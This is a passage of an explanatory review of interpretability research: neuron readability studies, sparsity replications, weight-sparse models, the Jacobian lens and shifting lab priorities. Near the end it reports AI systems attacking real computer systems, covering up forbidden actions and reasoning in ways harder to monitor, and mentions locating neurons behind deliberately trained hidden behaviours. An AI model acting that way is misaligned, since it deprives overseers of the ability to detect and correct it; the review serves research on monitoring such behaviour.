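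One "say a capital" neuron, described as activating on the word "is" in text about state capitals, had a strong effect by itself. The researchers tested it on 50 questions like the Dallas one, and in most of them they could change the top answer from the capital to the state by varying the neuron between zero and twice its normal activation. Transcoder features often need negative values to produce such an effect.

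The match with Haiku is encouraging, particularly since both the model and the units are different. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and they left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some descriptions also fit their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as words ending in "un".

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system that automatically groups and describes the neurons in a circuit. Their method is practical for large models because it doesn't need to load transcoders into memory, although the current software uses processors inefficiently.

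### How readable are neurons?

In 2023, researchers found most neurons in language models nearly impossible to interpret. Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion from such results. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions. Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

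The essay attributes most apparent mixing to gradual growth. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then extended to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the amount of training data or the size of the model.

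Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the language model figures are preliminary. The 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a job and on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

In Goodfire's November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

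AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In a test against random text, a second model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage. Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

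### What a neuron contributes

A third study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and examined what neurons add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

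A neuron's output can be easier to interpret than its input. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects of the two prompts are unrelated, and the neuron's automatic description, which is based on when it is active, doesn't mention John. A researcher who labels the nodes of a neuron graph from such descriptions could therefore miss a neuron's role in the answer.

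Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so the 1% figure doesn't mean that a fact has one neuron or a small circuit. The neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret each one, but explaining the answer would still require working out how they combine.

Neurons have a practical advantage when developers fine-tune a model, since each neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this correspondence in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, to find the neurons behind hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. They also selected neurons to detect harmful text. These usually did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both uses rely on finding relevant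 neurons, but neither requires a complete circuit.

### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

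Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number still rose in every family without experts:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
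| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts cover everything a model needs for its predictions in general, so a circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller. They are also hard to compare with the few hundred transcoder features active on a token, because those features leave part of the MLP outputs unexplained.

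The replication also found Goodfire's model less sparse than its headline figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the necessary share to 12%.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. In two other models of this kind, the neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests that much of the effect came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, but it plans a separate test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

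Another outside response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that one original purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions that predict a neuron's activity on ordinary text may be less reliable in such situations. Also, nobody outside the companies that build closed models can check the results on those models.

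### Models trained to have simple circuits

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the model itself easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they train small language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then remove as much of the model as they can without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few connections that are easy to interpret.

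In an ordinary model, a neuron has a weight for every entry of the residual stream, so it can have thousands of incoming connections, and a researcher has to decide which ones matter. In a weight-sparse model, training has removed most of these connections, and the researcher can study the model directly instead of through a transcoder.

Making the weights sparser makes the circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable, and the researchers don't expect to train frontier models this way. In a post on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they say their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which could help develop a general theory of how such models work. They also have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing ordinary model. Without a link between the two, a circuit in a sparse model reveals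 little about how Gemma or Llama answers a particular prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens shows which words a model's internal activity is likely to lead it to produce. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their colleagues on the paper included Ameisen, Lindsey and Piotrowski, who had all helped develop circuit tracing.

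The method starts with a question about small changes. If the residual stream at layer m changed slightly, how would the final vector change at the same token and at later ones? A matrix of gradients, the Jacobian, gives the answer for one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(m) = average of (change in final vector ÷ change in residual stream at layer m)

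To read a vector x at layer m, the method multiplies it by J(m), then applies the model's usual normalisation and conversion to logits. This produces a ranked list of tokens.

Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency from the details of one prompt. Suppose a small change in some direction raises the later score of "Texas" by 0.8 on one prompt, 0.1 on another and 0.3 on a third. The average is 0.4, so the lens associates that direction with "Texas", even on a prompt where the model never writes the word. The Jacobian in an attribution graph instead describes how signals travel on a single prompt.

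When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it only counted to five. While it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or classed a situation as fictional.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that a calculation with several steps has to pass its intermediate results through the residual stream, which is a reason to expect those results to be visible in this way. For the Dallas question, a researcher might look for "Texas" in the middle layers.

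But the lens doesn't trace connections between concepts, so finding "Texas" would not show what put it there or whether the model used it to reach "Austin". A researcher can test whether the model used a concept by swapping its strength with that of another, such as California, and checking whether the answer changes. This resembles the California swap in circuit tracing, but the researcher has no graph for predicting which later steps should change.

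The lens has other limitations. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers use an extension for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and it can't read most of what a model represents. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts a layer's activity into clusters and learns to discard those that produce poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that this version finds intermediate steps more reliably.

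Lenses take much less compute than transcoders because they need only one matrix per layer. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If a model has no published transcoders, a researcher could therefore use a lens to find promising concepts, then trace the model's neurons to look for the causes of those concepts.

### What the laboratories now prioritise

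On 1 December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress with experiments. On this view, a detailed circuit is useful if it helps solve such a problem.

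The team continued to contribute to circuit tracing after the change. Two of the people who signed the post, Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, also led the report on Gemma Scope 2, which came out the same month.

Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what models think at different levels of detail.

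A model's written reasoning may become less useful for spotting problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor internal activity directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

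Those reasons favour quick methods such as the Jacobian lens for monitoring, but they also give circuit tracing a possible role. An investigator who finds the concept "trick" in a model's activity still has to explain what caused it and how it affected the model's actions. Arora and colleagues make a related argument that circuits can reveal steps that never appear in a model's output. Circuit tracing is difficult to apply at scale, because an attribution graph explains one token of a fairly short prompt, while an agent may produce thousands of tokens before it does something harmful.

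Some researchers still pursue the older goal of reading a whole network like a computer program. Anthropic published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* in August 2026, well after the team began changing its priorities. Commercial interest continues too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

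Cammarata expects AI agents to do much of the work that has made circuits hard to study. They could examine neurons, follow their connections and run experiments to test each explanation, as the agents in Goodfire's second study already do for individual neurons. If agents can also do this for whole circuits, a graph with hundreds of neurons would be easier for them to study than for a person reading the neurons one at a time.
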